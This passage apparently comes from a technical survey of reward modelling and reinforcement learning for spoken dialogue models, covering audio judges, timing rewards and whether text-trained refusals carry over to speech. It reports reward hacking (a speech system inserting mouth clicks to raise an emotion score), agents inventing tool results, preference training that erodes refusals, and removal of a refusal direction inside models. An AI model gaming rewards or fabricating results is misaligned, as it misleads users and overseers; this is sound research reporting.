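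The trained judge, SageLM, agreed with people on the content of replies 82.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-4o reading Whisper's transcripts. These figures give half points for ties; counting only exact matches, the rates were about 71% and 61%. Training on content alone made a smaller version of SageLM worse at judging the voice, with accuracy falling from 37.8% to 30.0%. Training on the few thousand voice examples then raised it to 93.4%. Evidently, a small amount of data can improve accuracy a lot when the contrast is as plain as happy against sad.

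SageLM's advantage grew when the researchers tested it on replies from two real dialogue models. It agreed with people 88.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the transcript judge. Whisper made many errors transcribing Kimi-Audio's replies because of their pace and intonation, although people understood them without difficulty. These errors led GPT-4o to unfairly favor the other model. However, SageLM receives the user's question as text, so it can't tell whether a reply suits the way the user spoke.

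SageLM's explanations come from other models too. *GSRM* (2026) warns that speech judges trained on a teacher model's reasoning can inherit the teacher's mistakes about naturalness. Ge and colleagues also tried GRPO, rewarding the judge for correct scores without supervising its reasoning. In 39 of the 100 cases they checked, the explanation contradicted the score.

*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on examples from conversations, using about 11,000 preference pairs with 200 hours of speech. In most pairs, the preferred side is a recording of people talking, taken from YouTube, acted dialogue or a studio, and the rejected side is a synthetic version of the same words. In another 2,250 pairs, both sides are synthetic, but the preferred one has the fillers and fragments of ordinary talk, while the other sounds like written prose. The reward model averages its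 internal vectors over the conversation and converts the average into a single score.

It chose the real recording in 96.6% of the test pairs, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SageLM scored 50.8%, which is about chance, despite its excellent results on its own test. Gemini was slightly better at distinguishing written from spoken wording (98.8% against 97.2%), which can be done from a transcript alone.

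The 96.6% measures agreement with labels that the researchers assigned, not with listeners' judgments. Three annotators per pair checked 75 pairs and agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time on average. On the 20 pairs drawn at random, they agreed 76.7% of the time, with a standard error of nearly ten points. The reward model therefore picks the human recording more consistently than people seem to prefer it. SpeechAlign's pairs relied on the same imperfect rule that the human recording is the better one.

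The developers tested the model on three synthesisers not used in its training, and it still chose the human recording in 91% to 98% of pairs. It has therefore learned something more general than the flaws of one synthesiser. But spoken dialogue models produce only synthetic speech, so a reward model used to train them would have to rank one synthetic voice above another, which the main test doesn't measure. The model's scores also depend on the type of recording. Preferred conversations from YouTube scored around +0.8, while the median for preferred studio conversations was −0.24. Lu and colleagues have not yet used the model for training, and they caution that training could exploit such acoustic differences as shortcuts.

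### Hearing a tone and using it

A judge that receives audio may still ignore it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested this by recording the same sentence in two emotions and writing a fitting reply for each. The judge heard one recording and had to choose between the two replies, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55% of the time, and 65% when instructed to attend to emotion and prosody. When it heard both recordings and had to match them to the replies, it scored 91%. GPT-4o stayed below 58% in every version of the test.

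The researchers then tested the two skills separately. They asked each judge to name the emotion, and in another test they told it the emotion in writing and asked it to choose the better reply. In 26% of the cases where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply when it had to do both tasks at once. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion, so better recognition would help it, whereas Gemini needs to use the emotion it already recognises when choosing a reply. The difference matters for training because GRPO normally compares several replies to a single recording, which is the situation in which Gemini did badly.

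Longer conversations were harder still. In dialogues of about ten turns, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated and why, no judge scored above 55% from a single version. Five people who tried the same task scored 88% to 92%. Their scores varied much more on the single sentences, from 62% to 100%, so those sentences may have been ambiguous to some listeners.

Jeon and colleagues found that wording can mislead an AI judge about delivery. When two recordings had the same words, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the speaking style correctly 84% of the time. When the words differed, its accuracy fell to 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. People scored about 85% in both conditions. Across all five qualities in the test, people averaged 79%, while Gemini, the best of the AI judges, averaged 61.5%.

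The judges also rarely rated two recordings as equally good or equally bad. When two recordings tied on speaking style, Gemini was right 18% of the time and people were right 85% of the time. This could seriously harm GRPO training, which divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally good replies get 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. The average is 4.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the last reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. GRPO would assign the same advantages if one reply were right and three were wrong.

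### Eight answers to one question

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of whether a judge can rank answers for training. The researchers gave 40 prompts to each of two spoken dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and collected eight answers to nearly every prompt. People rated each answer's meaning from the transcript alone and its sound from the audio alone, both from 1 to 5. Five AI judges rated the same answers.

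The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the answers to a prompt matched the human ranking, averaged over all prompts. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judge | VITA-Audio: meaning | VITA-Audio: sound | Kimi-Audio: meaning | Kimi-Audio: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
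| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

On both models, every judge was more reliable at ranking meaning than sound. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a value of 0.70 means that the judge and people pick the same winner from two answers about 75% of the time. At 0.09 they agree about 53% of the time, so preference pairs chosen by such a judge would be close to random.

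Part of the gap arises because the answers differed less in sound than in meaning, and similar answers are harder to rank. For VITA-Audio, the variance of the human ratings within a prompt was 0.39 for sound and 1.07 for meaning. The paper does not report how well its human raters agreed with one another, so it is unclear how high a perfect judge would have scored. But whatever the reason for the low agreement, a reward model has to work with answers this similar.

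Correlations calculated across different prompts can hide the problem. Across all of Kimi-Audio's answers, Gemini 3 Flash's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.76 for both meaning and sound, and the difference appeared only in the comparison within prompts. ParaS2S's correlations mix many prompts and systems, so they may overstate how well its judge can rank similar replies. Gemini 3 Pro rated sound about a point lower than people did, but consistent harshness is harmless here because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Chen and colleagues responded to the weak sound ratings by applying preferences only to the text tokens, though they accept that a better audio judge might change their conclusions.

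### Rating safety

Most of the evidence that speech is unsafe is often in the words, so judges should do well with the transcript. Ivry and Watanabe tested this with their 24,000 altered dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe turns, which cover eight kinds of harm at five levels of severity, and a synthesiser spoke them in the original speaker's voice. Six audio judges rated the dialogues from the transcript, the sound or both, and a text-only Llama model was included for comparison.

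They measure sensitivity as how far a judge's average safety score falls below its score for the original dialogues, at the severity level where the drop is smallest. Llama had the largest drop, 0.46, when it read the correct transcript. With Whisper's transcripts, the drop shrank to 0.28, although the larger Whisper model got only about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong. These few transcription errors evidently hid some of the harm from the judge.

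In the main analysis, three audio judges had drops of 0.23 to 0.28 with their best type of input. Sound did not help them consistently. Adding it to the transcript raised the share of pairs of severity levels that Qwen2-Audio ordered correctly from 0.67 to 0.80, but Audio Flamingo's sensitivity was 0.15 with sound alone, compared with 0.28 with the transcript. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. With both sound and transcript, Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity was 0.23 in this analysis and −0.11 in a second comparison in the same paper.

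These averages don't show how many harmful dialogues a judge would miss, because the researchers set no cut-off between safe and unsafe. In the second comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash's smallest drop was 0.08, whether it was given the transcript or the sound. If its safe dialogues averaged 0.90, the unsafe ones at that level would average 0.82. Unless the scores hardly varied, any cut-off between those two averages would let many unsafe dialogues through or flag many safe ones.

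Error rates were measured only for the human raters, and the few unsafe dialogues they missed were all at the two mildest levels. The mildest level is a barely noticeable "hint of negativity or slight unease", which many people would not call unsafe. A judge that reacts strongly to it scores well on sensitivity but might penalize a model for discussing a bad day. Because GPT-4o put the harm into the words, the benchmark can't show whether a judge would object to a cruel voice saying something harmless.

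### Mouth clicks that pass for emotion

A judge that is accurate on existing recordings can still fail once a model is trained to raise its scores. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) documented this in CosyVoice 2, a text-to-speech system that was being trained to speak with a requested emotion. The reward came from a network that recognises emotion in speech. During training, the system began to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh bursts of air like "p" and "t" sounds, which raised its reward but made the speech worse.

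Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results from 1 to 5. Compared with SFT, training on the reward raised the emotion rating from 3.52 to 3.65 but lowered the naturalness rating from 3.72 to 3.61. The confidence intervals for naturalness overlap, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of harm. The clicks are better evidence because they show how the system earned reward without sounding more emotional.

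The training method made reward hacking easier. GRPO uses only the scores of sampled outputs, but this system received the reward network's gradient, which shows how to change the speech tokens to raise the score. If the network mistakenly scores some speech too highly, the gradient pushes the system toward producing it. Reward hacking in speech can be noticeable without a gradient from the judge or a strange noise. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a system that gained reward by cutting its speech short. Its developers reduced the problem by making the reward less sharp at the start of training and adjusting the learning rate.

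Wang and colleagues instead repaired the judge by retraining the emotion recogniser on 10,000 recordings labelled by people, using less certain target labels, mixtures of recordings, and small distortions chosen to cause mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on one unfamiliar Mandarin dataset and from 66.0% to 68.0% on an English one. Training the speech system on the repaired reward raised its ratings to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness, the best in the comparison. The researchers still needed the twenty listeners to confirm the improvement, because the faulty judge's scores had also improved.

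## Training words, sound and timing separately

Even a perfect judge gives a whole spoken answer a single score, and training has to spread that score over everything the model produced. In ten seconds of speech, Moshi generates 125 text tokens, perhaps 44 of which carry words, and 1,000 audio codes. GRPO gives all 1,125 tokens the same advantage, so when an answer scores poorly because of a wrong date, training penalizes the pause before the date and the codes for a breath as much as the date itself.

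### How a reward for words can spoil the voice

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the judge scores only factual accuracy. One of four sampled answers says "Canberra" in a voice that crackles, and the other three say "Sydney" in a clear voice. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely, including the codes for the crackle, and makes the codes for the clear voice less likely.

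In the next group the correct answer may have the clearest voice, so these chance effects would cancel out over a long enough training run. Until then the voice drifts at random, and the reward does not correct it. If the update covers only the text tokens, it still makes "Canberra" more likely but does not directly reinforce the crackle.

Adding a score for sound doesn't solve the problem. In one *WavAlign* experiment, Chen and colleagues built DPO pairs from the average of a score for meaning and a score for sound, each from 1 to 5. An answer that scores 5 for meaning and 2 for sound averages 3.5, so it is preferred to one that scores 2 for meaning and 4 for sound, which averages 3.0. That gap is just large enough for the pair to be included in the training data. If DPO covers all the tokens, it trains the model toward the audio codes of the worse-sounding answer.

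### WavAlign: preferences for text, examples for sound

Chen and colleagues also measured how the text tokens and the speech tokens each push on a model's weights during preference training. On average, the two pushes were in unrelated directions. Most of the push came from the text tokens, while the push from the speech tokens was weak and varied a great deal.

WavAlign therefore applies GRPO to the text tokens alone. At the same time, SFT on example answers, which covers both text and speech tokens, holds the sound in place. The two losses share a weight λ:

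$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{GRPO, text}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8\;\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4}$$

For each prompt, the model gives four spoken answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the audio of each from 1 to 5. R stands for these scores and R_max for the highest. The σ term is close to 0 when even the best answer is poor and close to 1 when it is good, and k sets how abruptly the term changes. Dividing the variance of the scores by 4, its maximum on this scale, gives a number between 0 and 1. Training thus relies on preferences only when at least one answer is acceptable and the answers clearly differ. To avoid sudden jumps, each step takes 90% of its weight from the previous step.

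λ can reach 0.8 when the scores are 1, 1, 5 and 5, but only 0.25 when they are 2, 3, 4 and 5. When they are 4, 4, 4 and 5, the limit is less than 0.04. Most of the weight is therefore on imitation unless the answers' scores differ widely.

The table shows results for the model VITA-Audio. The knowledge score is the average of five tests, and expressiveness is scored from 1 to 5. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and a higher score on it means a safer model.

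| VITA-Audio | Knowledge and reasoning (%) | Expressive speech | AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0 | 2.55 | 94.1 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 2.59 | 99.2 |
| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 | 65.0 |
| DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 | 96.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.4 | – | 98.8 |
| WavAlign | 57.6 | 2.91 | 97.1 |

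DPO on all tokens badly damaged both the answers and the voice, and limiting it to text tokens prevented nearly all of that damage. The choice of tokens mattered much less with GRPO alone, where the 0.8-point difference may be chance, since there are no error bars. It mattered more when GRPO was combined with SFT. On four reasoning tests, the adaptive mixture averaged 55.2% with GRPO on text tokens and 48.8% with GRPO on all tokens, compared with 51.9% for the untrained model. On a second model, Kimi-Audio, WavAlign raised knowledge from 69.1% to 70.8% and expressiveness from 2.56 to 2.90.

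Listeners preferred the WavAlign version of VITA-Audio in about 69% of comparisons and the original in 17.5%. They didn't hear versions trained by SFT or GRPO alone, so we can't tell whether the separation or the example answers led to this preference.

In the AdvBench column, which matters most for safety, DPO on text tokens cut the score by 23 points, even though it protected knowledge and expressiveness. The preference pairs rewarded good answers in a good voice, and only 74 of the 13,510 training samples came from collections that are recognisably about safety. The judge may also have marked refusals down as unhelpful, which would teach the model to comply whichever tokens the loss covers. This is only a guess, because the paper's discussion of its results doesn't explain the drop, and GRPO with a similar judge caused no such drop.

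### Four sets of preferences

The credit can also be separated in the data. Besides the pairs about meaning that they chose with Align-SLM's judging method, Arora and colleagues built three sets about sound, all from telephone conversations. They had their model speak each of its text drafts ten times and paired two recordings with identical words, so that only the sound could differ:

- **Sound quality (32,000 pairs).** The recording with the highest predicted listener rating beats the one with the lowest.
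- **Intelligibility (61,000 pairs).** A recording that a speech recogniser transcribes accurately beats one with clearly more errors.
- **Emotion (21,600 pairs).** The preferred recording is the one closest in emotion to what the person in the original conversation said at that point.

They trained one model on each set, one on the first three sets listed in the table's third row, and one on all four.

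| Training | Meaning (0–10) | Predicted sound quality (1–5) | Word errors (%) | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| The matching set only | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Meaning, quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | – |
| All four sets | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

Combining the sets helped intelligibility most, with almost no loss of meaning. Word errors fell to 1.0%, compared with 3.3% after training on the intelligibility pairs alone, probably because a recording that sounds clean is usually also easier to transcribe.

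The model trained on all four sets, including the emotion pairs, matched human emotion less well than the model with no preference training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the text judge gives higher scores to safe, generic replies, which leave little emotion to express. The sound-quality pairs could equally be responsible, if the network that predicts ratings gives higher scores to an even, studio-like delivery. The paper reports no emotion rank for the model trained on three sets, so its results can't show which explanation is right. The emotion pairs also made up only 13% of the total.

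Like Wu and colleagues with Moshi, they found that a loss on text alone worked best for meaning. Adding SFT on the speech didn't improve results further, whereas WavAlign depends on it. Their speech pairs may already have provided the same benefit. On a full-duplex model, the meaning score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. None of the four sets rewards good timing.

### What happens when a reward asks only for good timing

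A full-duplex model decides at every step whether to speak, so the score should cover timing as well as words and sound. The usual test, Full-Duplex-Bench, measures the takeover rate, which is the share of recordings in which the model takes the turn. The rate should be high when the user has finished speaking, and low when the user has only paused or when the model should give only a backchannel, a short "uh-huh" that shows the listener is following.

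*ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Moshi with GRPO on 43 hours of conversation. The reward depended only on timing, not on what the model said. It was the share of the model's utterances that overlapped the user by no more than a second, multiplied by the share that began within a second of the user's last words. If three of four utterances pass the overlap test and two pass the promptness test, the reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

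Plain GRPO made Moshi respond faster and interrupt more often. It took the turn in 70% of natural pauses, up from about 50%, and its answers became incoherent. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, it rambled about a friend's dog and repeated "you know" until the sample ended. The reward did not favor sensible answers over filler.

The ASPIRin method sorts the model's vocabulary into two groups, words and padding. GRPO then adjusts only the probability of speaking rather than staying silent, without favouring the particular words the model said. This cut the share of repeated two-word sequences to 5.4%, from 11.7% with plain GRPO.

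### Separating the decision to speak from the choice of words

*HIPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept both decisions in training but gave each its own reward. At every 80-millisecond step, the HiPLEX method splits the probabilities of Moshi's text tokens into two stages. In the paper's example with three possible words, padding has a probability of 49%, the token that ends a stretch of padding has 11%, and the words together have 40%. If the model speaks, "hello" has a 46% chance, so its overall probability is 0.40 × 0.46, or about 18%. The split leaves this probability unchanged and needs no new parameters. ASPIRin's published formula instead adds the words' raw scores, which in general doesn't give the model's true probability of speaking.

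In HiPLEX, a text judge scores relevance and coherence from 0 to 2, and that reward affects only the choice of words. Thirteen timing rewards affect only the decision to speak, and each applies only to the steps that could have caused the result. Suppose the user finishes at 5 seconds and the model answers at 8. Plain GRPO would make every token in that sample less likely, including the decision to answer. HiPLEX penalizes the three seconds of waiting but not the start of the answer. If the model starts at a good moment, HiPLEX rewards the step at which it started.

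For comparison, Jung and colleagues reproduced the GRPO training that Ohashi and colleagues used on Moshi, which rewards content as well as timing. The table shows their results beside ASPIRin's. The two groups used different training data, rewards and test settings, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| | Takes turn at synthetic pause (%) | At natural pause (%) | At backchannel moment (%) | After user finishes (%) | Relevance after interruption (0–5) | Delay after interruption (s) |
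|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, ASPIRin paper | 46.7 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 74.8 | 3.89 | 1.16 |
| Plain GRPO | 64.2 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 85.7 | 3.25 | 0.61 |
| ASPIRin | 48.2 | 48.6 | 36.4 | 76.5 | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| Moshi, HiPLEX paper | 41.6 | 57.9 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 3.77 | 0.85 |
| Reproduced GRPO | 100 | 45.4 | 30.9 | 99.2 | 3.94 | 0.66 |
| HiPLEX | 100 | 30.6 | 12.7 | 100 | 4.08 | 0.44 |

ASPIRin mostly avoided the damage plain GRPO caused, but improved only modestly over the original Moshi. HiPLEX made larger gains. Across three training runs, it took the turn at an average of 33% of natural pauses, compared with 50% for GRPO, and its answers were about as relevant.

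In the table, Moshi's 100% rate of taking the turn at synthetic pauses after GRPO, up from 41.6%, is probably misleading. The HiPLEX model also scored 100%, even though it took the turn least often at natural pauses. The synthetic recordings are short, and the pause comes within a second or two of the start, when a model may be greeting the user. Jung and colleagues tested this on the checkpoint that Ohashi and colleagues had released, which also scored 100%. When they ignored an opening greeting, its rate fell to 29.2%, and untrained Moshi's fell to 26.3%. Removing a second of silence that the software normally plays before a conversation raised untrained Moshi's rate to 98.5%.

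The near-perfect scores for answering after the user finishes are just as doubtful, because the test counts speech anywhere in the recording, so a model that always talked over the user would also get a perfect score. HiPLEX began talking before the user had finished in all 119 recordings, GRPO in 99% of them, and untrained Moshi in 39%. Some of that early speech may be harmless.

### Does separation protect the words?

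Jung and colleagues also ran HiPLEX without the content reward, so it trained only the decision to speak. The relevance score fell to 2.33, below untrained Moshi's 3.77, and almost 10% of three-word sequences were repeats. With the content reward, the score was 4.08 and the repeats almost disappeared. Plain GRPO without the content reward still scored 3.86.

This result suggests that a timing reward can harm the words even if it affects only the decision to speak, since the choice of words depends on the same weights. One possible cause is that raising the total probability of speaking raises each word's score in proportion to how likely the word already was. In the three-word example, the score for "hello" rises more than twice as much as the score for "thanks". Many such updates could narrow the model's vocabulary to the phrases it was already most likely to use. HiPLEX also used a learning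 rate four times the GRPO baseline's, which may account for part of the damage.

*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies DuplexPO to a different full-duplex model. DuplexPO also trains on timing alone, but without such damage. It leaves the vocabulary unchanged and restricts training to short windows around the moments when someone takes a turn, gives a backchannel or interrupts. The model receives the real conversation up to the start of the window, then continues it several times, and GRPO compares the continuations. Afterwards the researchers freeze everything except the speech generator and train that on speech.

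On a test with hesitant speakers, timing-only training cut the delay before answering from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds and the share of answers that began over the user's voice from 8% to 5%. SFT on the same human conversations lengthened the delay to 14.24 seconds. Timing-only training also slightly raised all eight scores for knowledge, instruction-following, comprehension and reasoning, so it can leave content intact, at least when it touches few tokens and starts from a model with solid instruction training. However, Li and colleagues report no safety test, and WavAlign's DPO results show that a model can keep its general knowledge while losing its refusals.

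No experiment compares DuplexPO and HiPLEX directly. The closest comparison uses a version of HiPLEX that gives credit to a fixed window around each event. Over three runs, this version took the turn at 50% of natural pauses, compared with 33% for the full method, but its answers scored higher for relevance, at 4.30 against 3.91. Which steps get credit matters, as well as how many. When Jung and colleagues chose the same number of steps at random, the model almost stopped talking and answered only 6.7% of users.

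### Rewards that silence can satisfy

The easiest way for a speech model to avoid interrupting people is to say nothing. Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (*STEERDUPLEX*, 2026) ran into this problem while training a version of Moshi to follow spoken instructions about tone, persona and pace. They taught those skills by SFT, then used reinforcement learning for timing and content. The loss covered only the text stream, including its padding.

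A silent model could earn credit for yielding to an interruption, so the researchers gave that credit only if the model had been speaking beforehand. They also rewarded it for keeping an answer going, and later for continuing through a user's "uh-huh". With these changes, the model answered 82.5% of interruptions properly, up from 72.5%, and broke into 9% of synthetic pauses, down from 26.5%. Its scores for following style instructions stayed about the same or rose slightly. The averages may somewhat overstate the model's performance, since they come from the three highest-scoring runs in pools of unequal size.

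In separate trials, 25 of 96 sampled answers were empty after training for promptness alone, 47 after training on a text score alone, and 41 after training on either of two scores for sound alone. Training on a combination of the rewards left four empty. The rewards may need to apply to different tokens, but they still have to be used together, because a shortcut that satisfies one will often fail another.

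Longer training brought back the conflict between timing goals. The reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.45 to 0.79, but the time the model kept talking after an "uh-huh" fell from 3.2 to 2.0 seconds. The model was learning to stop whenever it heard a voice. Even the version the researchers chose to report ended its turn while the other side was speaking in 32% of utterances on everyday tasks, up from 24% before reinforcement learning.

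The clearest safety gain came before any of this, from SFT data that included safety examples. The resulting model scored 99.3 on AdvBench, compared with 68.2 for Moshi and 5.3 for PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi that accepts instructions about voice and role. The baseline scores come from other test set-ups, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models with the same architecture and speaking style can evidently differ greatly in which requests they refuse.

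### Paying a spoken agent to admit failure

Most of these content rewards measure whether an answer is relevant. A voice agent that books flights or fills shopping carts also has to be truthful about what it has done, because the user can't see the results on a screen. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes this truthfulness in the reward for a full-duplex model that uses software tools while it talks.

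For requests with several steps, a model that completes everything and reports it accurately earns 1.2 if it starts within three seconds of the end of the request, 1.1 if it starts within eight seconds, and 0.9 if it starts later. If it completes only part of the request and says so, it earns 0.1 + 0.15c, where c is the fraction of steps done correctly. If it invents a result, it gets −0.95.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a three-step request. It succeeds promptly in the first, completes two steps in the second and one in the third, admitting both times that it did not finish, and makes up a confirmation number in the fourth. The rewards are 1.2, 0.2, 0.15 and −0.95, with an average of 0.15. Duopra's version of GRPO subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.05, +0.05, 0 and −1.10. Honest failure is roughly neutral when another attempt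 succeeds. If the first attempt had also failed honestly after two steps, the average would drop to −0.10, and each honest attempt would have an advantage of at least +0.25. Training therefore favors success over honest failure, and favors both over invention by a wide margin.

To calculate the score, a program reads the completed steps from the log of tool calls, so the agent can't earn the top reward just by claiming success. A judge model compares what the agent said with the results the agent had received by then, and the program checks the evidence that the judge cites. If the judge misses an invented result, the agent isn't penalized for inventing it, but the log still shows that the step is missing. A reward based only on how satisfied the user sounded would have scored a convincing lie as highly as a finished job.

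Duopra completed 44.7% of tasks in a spoken tool-use test when a backend model carried out its requests, up from 4.7% for the model it started from with the same backend. When Duopra called the tools itself, it completed 47.7%, compared with 26.0% after SFT alone. These figures don't measure how often it still claims to have done work it hasn't, which matters when more than half of the tasks fail.

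Duopra also shows that a loss computed on words can affect the voice indirectly. Its language model passes internal vectors to a separate speech generator. Reinforcement learning changed those vectors, and the speech became harder to understand although the generator had not changed. Chen and colleagues repaired this by retraining only the small layer between the two, so that it turned the new vectors back into the kind of input the generator was trained on. The repair targeted only the voice, and the model's spontaneous backchannels were still missing at the end.

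### What separate rewards give up

Separate training works best when the best choice of words doesn't depend on the voice, but it often does. Suppose a user says they just dropped their own birthday cake, and a listener rates four possible replies. A joke scores 5 in a lively voice and 1 in a quiet one, while sympathy scores 3 in a lively voice and 4 in a quiet one. Sympathy has the higher average across voices (3.5 to 3), and the lively voice has the higher average across words (4 to 2.5). A developer who uses these averages to choose the words and voice separately would pick lively sympathy, which scores 3, lower than either the lively joke or the quiet sympathy.

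The methods preserve this connection to different degrees. WavAlign's judge scores the complete spoken answer, so the model can learn to choose words that suit the voice, but the voice itself is trained only on the example answers. Arora and colleagues compare different voicings of the same words, which could in principle teach the model to suit its delivery to its words. However, their emotion score compares the model's delivery with that of a person's reply that used different words. If the person was joking and the model is apologising, the model scores higher when its apology sounds like a joke.

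This can matter for safety. A model might give someone in crisis the right advice in the cheerful tone of an advertisement, and neither a transcript judge nor a network that rates sound quality would penalize the mismatch.

Developers could have words and voice judged together without going back to a single score shared by every token. They could fix the words, sample several deliveries, have a judge listen and choose the one that best suits both the words and the user, and train only the audio codes on that choice. However, AI judges still rank similar voices so unreliably that the reward would be very noisy.

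## Whether safety training on text carries over to speech

Little of the training described so far teaches a model to refuse requests. Developers often expect the text backbone to provide this behavior, since it already refuses harmful written requests. They reason that the model will also refuse spoken ones, because the audio encoder turns speech into something the backbone handles much like text. They also expect the model to keep refusing after further training for other purposes.

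In a cascade, the middle step is almost trivial because the backbone reads a transcript. In an end-to-end model, any of these steps can fail, and few developers report checking them. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech and found safety tests for only 11.

### The refusals a speech model starts with

Most speech models refuse harmful requests given as text. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave six end-to-end models the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench as text, and the models refused between 86% and 99% of them. But in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same written requests to ten models, and 30% of SALMONN 13B's answers and 56% of Typhoon-audio's contained no refusal phrase. Both teams tested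 the models only after speech training, so it is unclear whether the language models underlying SALMONN and Typhoon-audio had never refused such requests or had stopped refusing them during that training.

It is harder to test whether a spoken refusal really comes from the backbone. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did so by intervening inside five models. A refusal nearly always opens with words like "I'm sorry", and a compliant answer with "Sure" or "Here". They therefore measured how strongly a model leans towards refusal by comparing the probabilities of the two kinds of opening:

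$$G = \log \frac{p(\text{refusal openings})}{p(\text{compliant openings})}$$

On harmful spoken requests, Qwen2.5-Omni's average G was 6.85, which makes a refusal opening about 940 times as likely as a compliant one.

At several layers, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction. They removed that direction from the vectors and measured G again. Removing it at layer 16 of the backbone's 28 lowered G by 7.10, to −0.25, so compliant openings became slightly more likely than refusals. Doing the same at the projector, which passes the encoder's output to the backbone, changed G by only 0.013.

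The most telling result came from a direction that Foo and Lee computed from written prompts, without the audio part of the model. Removing this direction while Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken requests had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. The model seems to refuse spoken requests largely through the same internal signal as written ones, and the argument for inheritance depends on this.

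Foo and Lee tried this transfer on only one model, and the size of the effect depends on the prompts. The harmful prompts were ordinary commands and the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction partly captures phrasing. With more natural harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. Qwen2.5-Omni is also a favourable case, because it refused every harmful spoken request before the intervention. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68% and Voxtral 60%. A sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused so few that Foo and Lee left it out.

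DeSTA2.5-Audio comes closest to a pure test of whether safety training on text carries over to speech. Its developers froze the backbone language model, so its refusals must come from training on text. It refused 87% of the harmful spoken requests. However, the backbone also receives a transcript from a speech recogniser, which makes the system partly a cascade.

### Recent models and plainly harmful requests

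*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first released in April, provides the best evidence that models still refuse harmful requests when they are spoken. The researchers adapted requests from existing text benchmarks and presented each one in writing, in clear neutral speech, and in speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise. The table shows the share of English requests that each model refused.

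| | Written (%) | Clear speech (%) | Varied speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| MiMo-Audio with reasoning | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

No model's score fell by more than 1.2 points between writing and varied speech, and both Gemini models refused more often when the request was spoken. In Chinese, the largest drop was 4.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash. Attempts to get around refusals succeed far more often, in both writing and speech. The same models also did much worse when the words were harmless and only the speaker's voice or surroundings made a request risky.

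Wang and colleagues rewrote prompts that were awkward to say aloud and discarded any recording whose automatic transcript had more than 5% word errors, so the models had little chance to misrecognise these requests. The transcript filter removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English, which makes the results less informative about speakers whose words speech recognition software often gets wrong.

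A high refusal rate in speech doesn't prove that a model's refusals carried over from text training. The companies don't publish what their safety training contained, and some of these models may have learned to refuse from spoken examples.

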